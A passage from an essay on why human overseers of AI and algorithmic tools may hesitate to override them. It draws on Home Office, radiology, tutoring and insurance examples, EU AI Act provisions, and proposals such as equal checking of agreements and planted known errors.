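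According to the *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, the Home Office said it had no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject any they considered inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because an official still has to enter it in another system. The Home Office also said that the tool does not recommend whether to grant someone's application or bail. The regulator accepted this explanation, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of documents about the tool secret and did not test whether officials felt pushed to agree with the recommendations.

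Both sides could be right. If there is no target for acceptances, perhaps nobody will criticize an official for rejecting too many recommendations. But explaining rejections takes time, and an official with many cases has little to spare. If each explanation took three minutes, an official who handled 60 recommendations a day would spend 18 minutes on explanations if they rejected 10% of the recommendations, and an hour and a half if they rejected half.

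The longer period for changing rejections is harder to interpret. It could make officials more willing to reject, because they can still change their minds. But once the period for changing acceptances has passed, officials can only change rejections to acceptances.

The Home Office may have good reasons for asking officials to explain why they reject the tool's recommendations. The explanations can reveal which of the tool's rules work badly, and having to give reasons might make an official think harder. Both arguments also apply to accepting recommendations. If an official accepts a bad recommendation without comment, the Home Office learns nothing about the rule behind it.

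Neither Privacy International's argument nor the Home Office's reply shows how officials behave. If the Home Office dropped the explanation requirement for a random group of officials and their rejections rose, that would show the requirement had been discouraging rejections. Only an independent check of the cases would show whether the extra rejections were correct. The tool is also only loosely comparable to modern AI because, according to the Home Office, it follows rules and is not trained on data.

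### Radiologists and what stays in the file

Radiologists face a similar problem if a patient sues. Suppose an AI flags a possible bleed in a brain scan, the radiologist dismisses the finding, and the patient turns out to have had a bleed. The AI's result can then become evidence against the radiologist.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. When the AI had missed it too, they sided with the patient about as often as when no AI was used. Telling the jurors how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist's defence.

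A radiologist who knew this would have a reason to follow up more of the AI's flags, including some that were probably false alarms. An unnecessary scan takes the patient's time and causes worry, but it is unlikely to end in a large lawsuit. However, these experiments measured jurors' opinions, so they cannot show that radiologists change their diagnoses. Real juries also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case before deciding.

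An earlier experiment did measure radiologists' decisions. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists look for lung cancer in chest X-rays with AI results, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file in some sessions and would be deleted in another. Wrong results led them to make errors they did not make without AI, but they made fewer of these errors when they expected the result to be deleted.

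This comparison comes close to separating automation bias from the fear of a recorded disagreement, because the radiologists received the same kind of advice and the only change was whether they expected the AI's result to be kept or deleted. They still made some errors when they expected it to be deleted, which suggests that they also trusted the AI too much. But six radiologists are too few for a reliable estimate of either effect. They may also have taken a hospital's decision to keep the result as a sign that the AI was accurate, which would make them follow it even if they did not fear a lawsuit.

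Deleting the AI's results would be a poor remedy, because a hospital needs them to find out why a diagnosis went wrong and a patient might need them in court.

### When a correction trains the AI

Companies can also use a reviewer's corrections to train the AI. Knowing this can change people's choices even if nobody is evaluating them, as Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. People who knew that their responses would train an AI rejected more unfair offers than others did. They still rejected more of these offers when they played again days later without training an AI.

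The players apparently wanted to teach the AI to be fair. An overseer might likewise correct an AI according to how it should behave in general, even when an exception would be better for the person concerned. The corrections would then differ slightly from the neutral record of human judgement that a company might assume it was training its system on. But the players were not overseeing an AI, and the game has no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether overseers become more or less accurate when they know they are training an AI.

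Overseers can also lose motivation if their corrections seem to have no effect. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The team updated the AI with these comments only once, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments mattered.

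The researchers then changed the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to review and share their comments with one another. The tutors liked both changes but remained unsure whether their work had any effect. With only eight tutors and no comparison group, the study cannot show that this uncertainty made them miss more errors. It does suggest that reviewers need to see what happens to their corrections, and redesigning the software cannot meet that need if the organisation does not use the corrections.

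### What the law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act treats overseers as a safeguard against the AI, but contains much less about what might discourage them from acting. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control the logs.

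An overseer can have all of this and still have good reason not to object. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. Article 14 mostly concerns power and knowledge. A case manager who could be fired for pressing for more days has the power to intervene and perhaps the knowledge, but also a strong motive not to use them.

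Oversight also depends on how much time reviewers have. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. An employer that expected this pace could get little oversight even from a qualified reviewer.

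The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end care based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first. The reassessment protects patients only if the clinician is free to disagree with the prediction, so regulators would also need to look at the clinician's performance targets.

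Keeping records creates a further difficulty. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations have to rearrange work to make it recordable, and that people then adapt to the record. Its example is employers that track office attendance by entry badges. Some employees responded by badging in, having a coffee and leaving. Amazon then required visits of at least two hours, which meant recording when people left as well.

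Chappidi and colleagues also surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems. Of these, 22% said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, and 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One respondent described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. But others said people had become more careful, and half of all respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation for the better.

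The respondents were describing many kinds of record, and often other people's behaviour, so these percentages do not measure how logging affects overseers. But they suggest that organisations should not assume a log shows what people would have done without it. Only 18% were concerned that their organisation might reuse its records for other purposes. An overseer might reasonably worry more about this, because a manager could later use a log kept for investigations to decide whom to dismiss.

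### Scrutinising agreement too

The override example suggests that employers could remove the pressure to agree by checking agreements as often as overrides. Let s be the probability that someone discovers a needless override. Overriding then pays when

q > 2s/(2s + 10d).

The earlier calculations assumed that s was 1. If an employer checks a random 10% of all decisions, and errors are found only through those checks, s and d are both 0.1 and the threshold returns to 1/6. The threshold is the same at any checking rate, as long as both kinds of decision are checked equally often. But rare checks give reviewers little reason to put effort into any decision, so the employer cannot cut them to almost nothing.

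The Home Office could also choose a random sample of recommendations in advance and ask officials to explain their decisions on those, so that the extra work no longer depends on whether they accept or reject a recommendation. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would only reverse the problem, since reviewers could meet the quota by rejecting sound recommendations.

The case for equal checking rests mainly on this reasoning, because the insurance and immigration cases show unequal scrutiny but neither included a comparison with equal scrutiny. A direct test would give all reviewers the same AI and the same cases, and randomly vary whether managers check only disagreements with the AI or a sample of all decisions. If the reasoning is right, reviewers in the second group would accept fewer of the AI's errors without getting better at recognising them.

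### Planting known errors

Checking a decision takes time, and sometimes nobody can establish the right answer. Employers can avoid both problems by inserting cases with a known error. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and people discover ten of them. If the employer adds another 100 that it always checks, the chance of discovering any given error rises from 10% to 55%, and the threshold for overriding falls from 67% to 27%.

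Duolingo's fake cheating alerts are the best evidence that planted errors can measure oversight. But Duolingo did not compare reviewers who faced planted alerts with reviewers who did not, so its experiments do not show that people are more careful when they expect to be tested.

A planted denial must never stop a real patient's care, so an insurer would do better to test reviewers with old cases whose outcomes it knows, such as denials that a judge later overturned. It should also include old recommendations that looked odd but were right, because otherwise reviewers could pass by rejecting anything unusual.

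### Keeping feedback private

Telling reviewers privately which errors they missed could help them improve without the public embarrassment that tennis umpires face. The debt collectors at Omega Corp learned from detailed private feedback, and the tutors wanted to know whether their corrections mattered. This evidence is indirect, because the collectors were not overseeing an AI and nobody compared private with public feedback. Private correction could also make reviewers complacent if repeated mistakes have no consequences.

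Employers could go further and withhold individual logs from the managers who decide on pay and dismissal, while preserving them for investigators. This might help, because the radiologists in the experiment followed wrong advice less often when they expected the record to be deleted. But reviewers would have to believe that managers couldn't see the logs, and a company that had already disciplined people for disagreeing with an algorithm would find it hard to convince them.
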